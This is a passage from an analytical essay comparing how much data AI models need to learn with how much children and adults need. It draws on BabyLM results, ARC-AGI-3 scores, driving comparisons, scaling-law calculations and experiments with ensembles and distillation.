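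Models trained on this little text show little world knowledge. In the 2024 round, scores on EWoK, a test of such knowledge, were near chance even with 100 million words of training text. The leading 10-million-word entries of September 2026 scored between 50% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 95% for people. On entity tracking, the same entries scored between 17% and 29%, where guessing among the five possible answers gives 20%. A four-year-old who has heard a similar number of words knows that a cup moved from the table to the shelf is no longer on the table. On a test of everyday physical common sense, none of the entries scored more than about 3 points above chance.

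Models also fall short in understanding conversation, and here researchers have compared them with children directly. One 2025 study, which Charpentier and colleagues gave an award, tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for instance by giving too little information. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still did much worse than children.

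The ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt appears later still. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism behind it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 19 to 38 times a 12-year-old's 133 million. These figures measure how long the model trained, so repeating a smaller amount of text might be enough.

The amounts of text also depend on the training method, so a threshold measured with one method can be far too high for another. Earlier work found that models like RoBERTa need more than a billion words before they generally prefer a grammatical rule to a superficial cue, such as whether a sentence contains the word "the". The 2023 version of that test uses a scale from −1, for always following the cue, to 1, for always following the grammatical rule. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after training on 100 million words, while RoBERTa scored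 0.24 after training on 30 billion.

### Models trained on children's video

One explanation for the poor results on world knowledge is that people rarely write down what everyone can see. If so, a model that saw what a child sees should learn more from the same words. To test this, researchers have trained models on recordings from cameras that children wear on their heads.

*Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from one child between 6 and 25 months old, about 1% of the child's waking time. The recordings contained about 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model learned to distinguish the images recorded at the same moment as an utterance from mismatched ones. Given a word and four images from the same child's recordings, it picked the right image 62% of the time, compared with 25%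 for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67%.

That is a remarkable result for 61 hours, but the test covered only 22 words, mostly for things the child saw often. On photographs of isolated objects, accuracy fell to about 35%. The model had learned to connect some words with familiar scenes, but a two-year-old understands much more about what those words mean.

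Orhan and Lake (2024) trained vision models on a larger collection, 200 hours of one child's recordings, and the best reached about 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The BabyView project recorded nearly 500 hours from several children. Models trained on these recordings improved with more video but remained worse than models trained on curated images, especially at visual tasks.

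Nobody yet knows how much video a model would need to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2021 Orhan extrapolated from smaller experiments that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of visual experience. Two years later, Orhan estimated that a larger model with sharper images could do it with about 20,000 hours, less than a child's waking time by age five. Most of the difference came from letting the model and the image resolution grow along with the amount of video, so these forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions.

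None of this shows that sight makes up for missing text. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) tested this more directly in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* by training models on captions with and without the pictures. The pictures helped models learn word meanings when text was very scarce, but the advantage mostly disappeared with more text. This and the BabyLM image track results suggest that sensory input explains little of the gap for current methods. A method that learned from watching and acting as children do might get far more from the same video.

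### A different gap for each ability

Models already need little more distinct text than a child does to learn basic English grammar, as measured by BLiMP. The previous section's 2,300-fold ratio for Pythia overstates this gap, because ELC-BERT reached a similar grammar score with a child's 100 million words, though it needed hundreds of passes over them. Wilcox (2025) concludes that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from human-scale text but do not yet learn them in the way people plausibly do.

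The available figures suggest that models need tens of times as much text as a child to learn from examples in a prompt. The gap is probably larger for common sense, since models were still improving at ten times a child's amount of text and beyond. The experiments show that 100 million words are too few for learning the norms of conversation, but not how many would be enough. Specialised factual knowledge should be considered separately, because neither a model nor a person can learn a fact that is missing from what they read. Some of the extra text that models need for this knowledge supplies missing facts, and a more efficient learner would need that text too.

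A forecast that starts from the overall ratio of about 300,000 therefore averages over abilities where models may have already closed the gap and others where they are far from closing it. Grammar is a poor guide to when AI could learn a new job from a few examples, because models need less text to learn grammar than any other ability.

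## How quickly does a trained model learn something new?

The comparisons so far start both learners near zero, the model with random parameters and the person as a newborn. But a pretrained model can build on what it has already learned, as can an adult who takes up a new board game. A model could need 100,000 times as much text as a person to become competent and still learn its next skill from as few examples as a person would. For forecasts about work, the data needed to learn one more skill may matter more than the data needed for pretraining, because a developer pays for pretraining once and can then use the same model for every job.

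Developers can teach a trained model a new skill by adjusting its parameters in post-training. The model can also learn in context, with no change to its parameters, because it bases each prediction on all the text in its prompt, including any examples. Given three sentences in an invented notation, a strong model can often write a fourth. What it learns this way is available only while the text stays in the prompt, which has a maximum length, although a model can write notes and reread them later. Researchers can measure data efficiency on a new skill by counting the examples or attempts a model needs before it succeeds and comparing that with the number a person needs.

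### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 makes this comparison with 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as flowers, so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and goals (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes.

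The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent working out the rules. If the human baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and the score for a game is capped at 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

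The human baseline is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so the average person falls short of it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. Models' official scores come from 55 harder games that the foundation does not publish.

The best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. On the standard set-up, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gave 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, and his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Scores are higher on set-ups adapted to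 a developer's own models. The last column below comes mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the set-up.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
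| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

A score of 79% probably falls short of 100% mostly because of unfinished levels, since ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. If a model finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 79% would mean it took about 13% more actions than the baseline.

### What the adapted set-up changes

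The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time, and that the set-up dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar changes, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. By this measure, it needed about half as much experience as the typical successful person.

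The adapted set-up is the better guide to how much data a trained model needs. It gives the model no extra experience of the game, and people can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it treats every developer's models alike, and argues that a truly general AI should manage with it.

Set-ups that people design for these particular games are harder to interpret. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. The models scored about 99% on the public games without any change to their parameters. However, the researchers used a stronger model to rerun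 games that scored below 80% and kept the better result, so the score leaves out the actions taken in the discarded attempts.

Training on similar games could also make a model look like a faster learner than it is. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, possibly for millions of puzzles. The model has then had a lot of relevant practice before it is tested on a new game. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 one of those puzzles as a grid of numbers, the model correctly named the colour each number stood for, although the prompt didn't mention colours.

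The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games differ from the public ones and from each other, but outsiders can't tell how many similar games model developers used in training. Some otherwise capable models score low on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another. For example, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, which has static puzzles instead of games, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

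Some learning certainly happens during play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% in ARC Prize's competition, running offline on a single graphics processor. The agent tests guesses with short bursts of moves, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can reread. It does not train on the test games, so anything it knows about a particular game's rules must come from playing that game. It is less clear how much its earlier training and purpose-built set-up help it find those rules.

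Saving actions also takes a lot of computation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if spread over the 55 hidden games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### The data developers buy for each skill

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, takes a much less favourable view of models' learning, based on how developers post-train them. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, grading rules and explanations of their reasoning. There are job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

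The training method explains part of this demand. In GRPO, a common method, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, and a program or another grader scores them. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails equally, the model learns nothing, so developers may first need human demonstrations to make an occasional success possible. If the grader only marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, the model gets at most one bit of feedback per attempt, however long the attempt is.

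Patel's evidence shows what developers buy, which may be much more than a model needs to reach a new employee's standard. Developers want a model that works reliably without being taught again in every conversation. They can also spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, as Patel notes, so inefficient training can be very profitable. But developers would have little reason to spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if a few examples in the prompt were enough for most professional work. Their spending is good evidence that in-context learning falls short for many skills.

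This can be true even if models learn new games faster than people do. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work when they already know the field well and can check their answers exactly. The puzzle games need little specialised knowledge and make it obvious when a player has finished a level, whereas a securities filing needs a lot, and its author may not find out for months whether it was any good.

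### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example of human data efficiency. A teenager can learn with about 20 hours of practice, while companies developing self-driving cars use data from fleets of cars. Driving a billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour would take about 33 million hours, or 1.7 million times as long as the teenager's practice.

That ratio leaves out the teenager's first 16 years, when they learned how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a road is. If all of the roughly 93,000 waking hours in those years count, the ratio for a billion miles falls to about 360. Patel allows for this experience and still puts the gap between teenagers and the systems built by Waymo and Tesla at three to four orders of magnitude. He gives no fleet total, but at 30 miles an hour his range would require roughly 3 to 28 billion miles. The comparison is rough because companies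 may collect many miles that they never use for training, and most of a teenager's waking hours have little to do with roads.

The two learners also have to meet different standards. A company that removes the driver needs a system that can handle very rare events, while a teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner. Some of the fleet data goes toward that extra reliability.

Model size may matter too. A self-driving model has to run on a computer in the car and react within a fraction of a second, which limits how many parameters it can have. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same loss, so a model too large for the car might learn from fewer miles of driving.

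Steven Byrnes accepts that the teenager's life experience counts, but argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of video, games and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone could, they probably would have done so, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Byrnes also doubts that the size of the car's computer explains why nobody has demonstrated this. A laboratory could test a larger model in a simulator, so the limit on size isn't enough by itself to explain it, though the cost of training might be.

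Robotics is a similar case, but it doesn't require near-perfect safety. Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, whereas models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended physical work.

### How much prior knowledge helps people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. They made versions with the same layout and rules but different graphics or controls, and gave each version to a different group of 120 people. They did not tell the players the goal.

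| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
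| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 minutes |

With all those cues hidden, people explored almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with about three in the original game. Many gave up, so the average may understate how hard the game had become. Knowing what a key or a ladder is for helped, but people relied more on general assumptions, for example that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

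Dubey and colleagues also tested an AI agent that started with no knowledge of the world. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. The agent needed about 4 million actions, whether or not the graphics were familiar. People needed about 3,000 actions with familiar graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, so changing the graphics cut the gap from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the full game, hiding every cue made people take 11 times as long. If it made them take 11 times as many actions in the smaller game, the gap would still be about 120-fold.

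Prior knowledge therefore explains much of people's advantage in these games, but the experiment can't show whether it explains all of it. Even in the hardest version, players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they themselves struggled to finish the game, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

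The agent's millions of actions are a poor guide to how quickly current models learn, because it had to acquire basic knowledge while learning the game. GPT-6 Astra started the ARC-AGI-3 games with knowledge from pretraining and post-training, and it needed fewer actions than people. People could also rely less than usual on what they already knew, because the games' designers had removed familiar symbols and objects.

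### Where the gap has already closed

A trend fitted to ARC-AGI-3 scores would already show models matching people. On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline for actions in September 2026, about six months after the best model scored 0.5%. On the standard set-up, the best score in November was still 21 points below the baseline. However, it was well above the average tester's estimated score on the easier public games.

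We can't estimate the yearly improvement factor that a longer forecast needs from these results. Models went from finishing almost no levels to finishing nearly all of them within months. We can't calculate a ratio of actions for a level that a model never finishes, and once it finishes them all, the score's 100% cap leaves little room to measure improvement.

The gap between trained models and people has closed for short, self-contained puzzles with fixed rules, few possible moves and a clear sign of success. ARC Prize cautions that its games are less complex and open-ended than the real world. For driving, operating robots and much professional work, the available comparisons suggest that trained models still need far more data than people. To fit a trend for those skills, researchers would have to measure how many hours or examples successive models need to perform as well as a newly trained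 person.

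## How much data would a far larger model save?

Larger models can reach a given level of performance with less training text, so building a model as large as a brain might narrow the gap with humans. Early evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on as many as 23 billion tokens of web text and compared how much text each one needed to reach the same loss. The smallest model that could reach that loss needed almost 100 times as much text as a very large one. In another comparison, a model 2.2 times larger than the most compute-efficient size for a given loss reached that loss in 45% fewer training steps but used 20% more compute.

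Kaplan and colleagues suggested that big models may matter more than big data, and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues overturned that advice, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* links part of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of their counts. But the finding that larger models use data more efficiently has held up, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents it separately from the discarded advice.

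The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Dwarkesh Podcast puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is at least 20 times larger, and people might need so little text mainly because their brains are so big. If so, developers could match human data efficiency by making models ten or a hundred times larger.

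Developers usually make models larger to get a lower loss, so they increase the amount of training text too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a compute-optimal model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need more than 2 quadrillion tokens, about 10 million times what a person takes in by adulthood. A brain-sized model could save text only if developers trained it on far less than the compute-optimal amount.

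### The most that size can save

The scaling law puts a limit on this saving. In a compute-optimal model, the size penalty A/N^α and the data penalty B/D^β satisfy α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and together they add up to

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large and trains on a smaller amount of text, D′. Its size penalty disappears, so its data penalty can be as large as both penalties were before without raising the loss:

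B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging this gives the saving in text:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The constants A, B and E have dropped out, so the saving depends only on the two exponents. The published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, give an 8.5-fold saving. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a 7.1-fold saving. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument in his essay for Dwarkesh Podcast and rounds the saving to about tenfold.

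A finite increase in size saves less. If the model becomes m times larger, its size penalty falls to m^−α of its old value, and the saving is

(1 + (β/α) × (1 − m^−α))^(1/β).

| Increase in model size | Reduction in text, published constants | Reduction in text, corrected constants | Increase in compute, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
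| 20-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold | 19-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold | 160-fold |
| Unlimited | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold | Unlimited |

For small increases in size, these results agree well with the older experiments. A model 2.2 times larger would need 46 or 47% less text, close to the 45% reduction in steps that Kaplan and colleagues found. A model 20 times larger, roughly the size of a brain, would achieve more than half of the largest possible reduction in text. Making that model infinitely large would cut the text it still needs by less than half.

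Patel says different constants wouldn't change the nature of this result, and the formula supports this. For any positive β, the limit is below e^(1/α), which is about 19 when α is 0.34. A limit of 100,000-fold would require α to be below 0.087. Doubling a model's size would then cut its size penalty by only 6%, compared with 21% under the published constants.

Llama 4 Scout trained on about 300,000 times as much text as a 12-year-old has taken in. If Scout were compute-optimal, unlimited size would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 8.5, leaving a gap of about 35,000-fold. This one-off reduction would bring forward the forecast date for matching human data efficiency by about two years if data needs fall threefold each year, or about five years if they fall by a factor of 1.5.

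We can also start from the amount of text a person takes in, 200 million tokens. According to the formula, an infinitely large model that read that much text once would only match a compute-optimal model about a thousandth of Chinchilla's size, with 50 to 70 million parameters and about 1.5 billion training tokens.

### Small models trained on a lot of text

Unlimited size would save more for the many models that developers keep below the compute-optimal size to make them cheaper to run. If r is the ratio of the size penalty to the data penalty, the same derivation gives a saving of

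(1 + r)^(1/β).

The table below applies this to two of DeepMind's models and to two illustrative models trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1.

| Parameters and training tokens | r, published constants | Largest saving, published constants | r, corrected constants | Largest saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion, 300 billion | 0.21 | 2.0-fold | 0.38 | 2.4-fold |
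| Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.51 | 4.4-fold | 1.1 | 7.4-fold |
| 400 billion, 15 trillion | 0.55 | 4.8-fold | 1.4 | 11-fold |
| 8 billion, 15 trillion | 2.1 | 55-fold | 5.5 | 166-fold |

The 8-billion-parameter model could save so much text mainly because its developer trained a small model on a large amount of text to make it cheap to run. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model of about 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss on about 640 billion tokens. Making the model four times larger would cut the text 23-fold, and making it infinitely large would cut what remains by only another factor of seven.

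This also explains how Kaplan and colleagues could find an almost 100-fold difference when the compute-optimal limit is about eightfold. The smallest model that can reach a given loss needs so much text that its data penalty almost disappears. Its r is then very large, so a bigger model would need far less text to reach the same loss.

Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model took in about 110,000 times as much text as a 12-year-old, so a saving of 55-fold to 166-fold would leave a gap of roughly 700-fold to 2,000-fold. For size alone to explain a 300,000-fold gap at 40 trillion tokens, the size penalty would have to be 33 to 100 times the data penalty. Under either set of constants, a model would have to be as small as about 5 million parameters to reach that ratio, and leading models are about a million times larger.

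Self-driving models are also small, because they have to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which could hold at most about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. But constants fitted to text can't show how much driving data a larger model would save.

### How far the formula can be trusted

These calculations apply the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. A compute-optimal model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million tokens of language has one token for every 500,000 synapses. Relative to the amount of language each learns from, the brain is about 10 million times larger than a compute-optimal model.

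The few experiments that went even slightly in this direction had discouraging results. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, five runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the formula fitted them badly. Some of these models had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar compute. The researchers could not explain the high losses and left the five runs out of their main fit. If very large models generally do this badly with little text, the formula overstates how much text a larger model can save. However, the high losses may have come from a problem with how these models were trained.

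Another weakness is that the formula adds the two penalties together, which assumes that extra parameters are equally useful however much text the model has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on 404 training runs from earlier work and 134 of their own. They found that extra parameters generally help more when there is also more text. The formula's errors were largest where size and text were most out of balance. They proposed a version that raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

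L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The limit on the saving is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β), because the loss stays the same whenever the sum inside the brackets does. But the new formula changes the fitted exponents, which lowers the limit from 14-fold to 7.7-fold for the runs from earlier work and from 8.1-fold to 2.7-fold for the team's own runs. On the team's runs, the new formula also predicted the loss of models larger than any used in the fit with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the original formula.

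The case for replacing the original formula is weaker for the Chinchilla experiments, where Videau and colleagues found that the two penalties were closer to independent and the new formula was about as accurate as the original. Their results therefore give little reason to revise the estimate of 7-fold to 8.5-fold for Chinchilla, but they show that the limit can vary with the data and the model design.

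Kaplan and colleagues fitted two formulas that imply very different limits on the saving. One relates loss to model size and the number of training steps, and implies that an infinitely large model would need 23 times fewer steps than a compute-optimal one. They warned against trusting this formula for very large models. The other relates loss to model size and the amount of distinct text. If we apply the same compute-optimal condition to it, the saving is at most about 2.4-fold. They also had little evidence about small amounts of text, and their fit was poor at about 20 million tokens, which was enough for only 40 parameter updates per pass.

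The Chinchilla formula describes models trained on their text only once. Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters for several epochs on 200 million tokens, strongly discouraging large parameter values to limit memorisation. The size penalty fell much faster as the models grew, with an exponent of about 1.02 instead of 0.34. But the benefit of size also ran out sooner. According to their fitted curve, the 1.4-billion-parameter model was already within about 0.04 of the lowest loss that a single model of any size could reach with this recipe.

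For a compute-optimal model, these formulas give a limit on data savings of between about 2-fold and 23-fold. The exact limit is uncertain, but even the highest estimate is far below the thousands-fold or more needed to match a person.

### Are people on a different curve?

Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models. Human learning could have different exponents, or it could have the same exponents and a much smaller B. In the second case, people and models would improve at the same rate as they got more parameters or data, but people would need much less data to reach the same performance. With the published constants, dividing B by 19 would reduce the text needed by the remaining factor of 35,000. With the corrected constants, B would have to be divided by about 49 to close the gap left after the 7.1-fold saving.

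Training on images as well as text doesn't seem to have moved models onto a better curve. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that combining several kinds of data has been useful but has not greatly changed the exponents. According to the essay, none of the usual explanations for human data efficiency is satisfactory.

In a more favourable version of the brain-size argument, size explains part of the gap, and prior knowledge and better ways of learning from experience explain much of the rest. Lifespan limits how much experience a person can get, but evolution could add synapses in exchange for greater energy use. A very large brain that learns from little data would make sense under those conditions, even though a comparably large model trained on little data would be a poor use of compute for an AI developer.

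Patel's calculation is compatible with this view but suggests that size plays a fairly small part. Measured in orders of magnitude, an 8.5-fold saving covers about a sixth of a 300,000-fold gap. Increasing size would close more of the gap for small models trained on huge amounts of text, but much of their data use comes from developers' decisions to keep them small.

Steven Byrnes thinks that treating the brain as an enormous language model gives a coherent but wrong explanation of why people need less data. He rejects it because the brain differs from these models in many other ways. For example, people keep learning throughout their lives, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. If these differences matter, a scaling law fitted to language models may explain very little about why people learn efficiently.

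It is also unclear how many parameters a synapse is worth. A discussion of *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* suggests that one synapse might need several parameters to represent its strength, how quickly it recovers and how it responds to different chemical signals. If each synapse were worth ten parameters, the brain would be 200 times the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model instead of 20 times, but the saving would rise only from about 4-fold to about 6-fold. Even at a million parameters per synapse, the saving could not exceed the limit for an infinitely large model.

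The same discussion raises the question of why language models remember so many more facts than people if the brain has far more storage. One possible answer is that people never encounter most of those facts, so remembering fewer of them wouldn't show that the brain has less capacity.

Developers could test the brain-size argument more directly by training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 200 million tokens. One pass through the text would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Memory would be a bigger problem, since the parameters alone would take 200 terabytes at two bytes each. The model would probably need several passes, because one pass at the batch size Kaplan and colleagues used would allow about 380 updates. If it performed far better than the scaling laws predict, that would be strong evidence that size explains much more of the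 gap than these calculations suggest.

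## How much can extra computing on the same text save?

Besides training a larger model, developers can spend extra compute on a fixed amount of text by going through it many times, training several models on it and averaging their predictions, or training a new model on the output of an earlier one. None of these methods needs more human-written text, so any improvement counts as a gain in data efficiency.

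### Repeating the text

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that, for its models and data, training for up to four epochs on the same text was nearly as good as training on fresh text. Beyond four epochs, the gains from more compute shrank quickly, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). The 2023 scaling law treats repeated text as a smaller "effective" amount of fresh text, which implies that another epoch never does harm.

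In practice, models eventually overfit. They memorise details of the training text, and their predictions on other text get worse. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team acknowledged this and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the law. Lovelace and colleagues later proposed a formula that includes a penalty for overfitting. For a model with N parameters trained for R epochs on U distinct tokens, it gives

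L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The last term is zero for a single epoch and grows as the model gets larger or repeats the text more often. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) calculated that this implies the lowest loss with 100 million tokens comes at around 10^18 operations, roughly 600,000 times less compute than Chinchilla used. Beyond that point, more compute at first raises the loss. They trace part of the problem to Lovelace's team using the same protection against overfitting at every scale.

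### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues first tried a standard recipe in their experiments with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They chose the best model size and number of epochs but kept the usual protection against overfitting. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

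The usual protection is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, so a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up. Developers often set weight decay to 0.1. In these experiments, the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and about 30 times the usual setting, 3.2, for the two largest. With these values, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 as model size approaches infinity.

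The standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had a multiplier of 2.09 without extrapolating model size, so most of this gain is available at a modest scale.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines models that trained separately on the same text. Kim and colleagues gave each model different random starting parameters and a different order of text, then averaged the models' outputs for each prediction. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the fitted limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss for an unlimited number of these models was 3.34.

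The best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. When Kim and colleagues trained each member for longer with less weight decay, the members overfitted more, but the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, they suggest that text may contain many useful features and that a single model tends to learn only some of them. Models that learn different features can then compensate for what the others miss.

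If both the number and the size of the models grow without limit, the estimated loss falls to 3.17, for a multiplier of 5.17. This estimate depends on two rounds of curve fitting, one for the number of models and one for their size. The best ensemble the researchers trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and a multiplier of 3.75, which is the safer figure to use.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of computing because every member has to process the prompt. Kim and colleagues reduced the computing needed with distillation. They had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over a single well-tuned model.

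More surprisingly, distillation also worked with only one original model. A new model of the same size did better than the model whose output it trained on, and about matched the 3.43 limit for single models. All the information about language still came from the original 200 million tokens. Other work has found that training on a model's own output can make models worse, but here the researchers mixed in the original text.

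Kim and colleagues then tried similar methods on Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model, using 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The table below gives its average score on three mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| Also with smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Also with repeated text | 35.8% |
| Also with eight models averaged | 40.6% |
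| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the 73-billion-token run used the original settings, and smaller batches alone added almost four points at 4 billion tokens. The saving would probably be smaller against a better-tuned reference. It also applies only to the mathematical text, since Llama had already been pretrained on much more data.

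### Would the saving hold with more text?

To see how the savings change with scale, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. For each recipe they fitted

L = E + A/D^α

and found similar values of α, between 0.23 and 0.24, and of E, between 1.89 and 1.96.

Suppose two recipes share the same α and E and differ only in A. They reach the same loss when A₁/D′^α = A₂/D^α, so

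D′/D = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the amount of text, so the better recipe saves the same proportion of data at every scale. It shifts the curve without making it steeper, so doubling the text cuts the data penalty by the same percentage as before.

The published numbers roughly agree with this. If α is 0.235 and E is 1.92, the penalty at 200 million tokens is 1.83 for the standard recipe and 1.25 for the best ensemble limit. Raising their ratio, 1.46, to the power of 1/0.235 gives about 5.1, close to the published 5.17. The same calculation gives the figures marked "about" below.

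| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | about 1.6 |
| One model of any size, strong weight decay (extrapolated) | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| One 300-million-parameter model, distilled from eight | 3.36 | about 2.8 |
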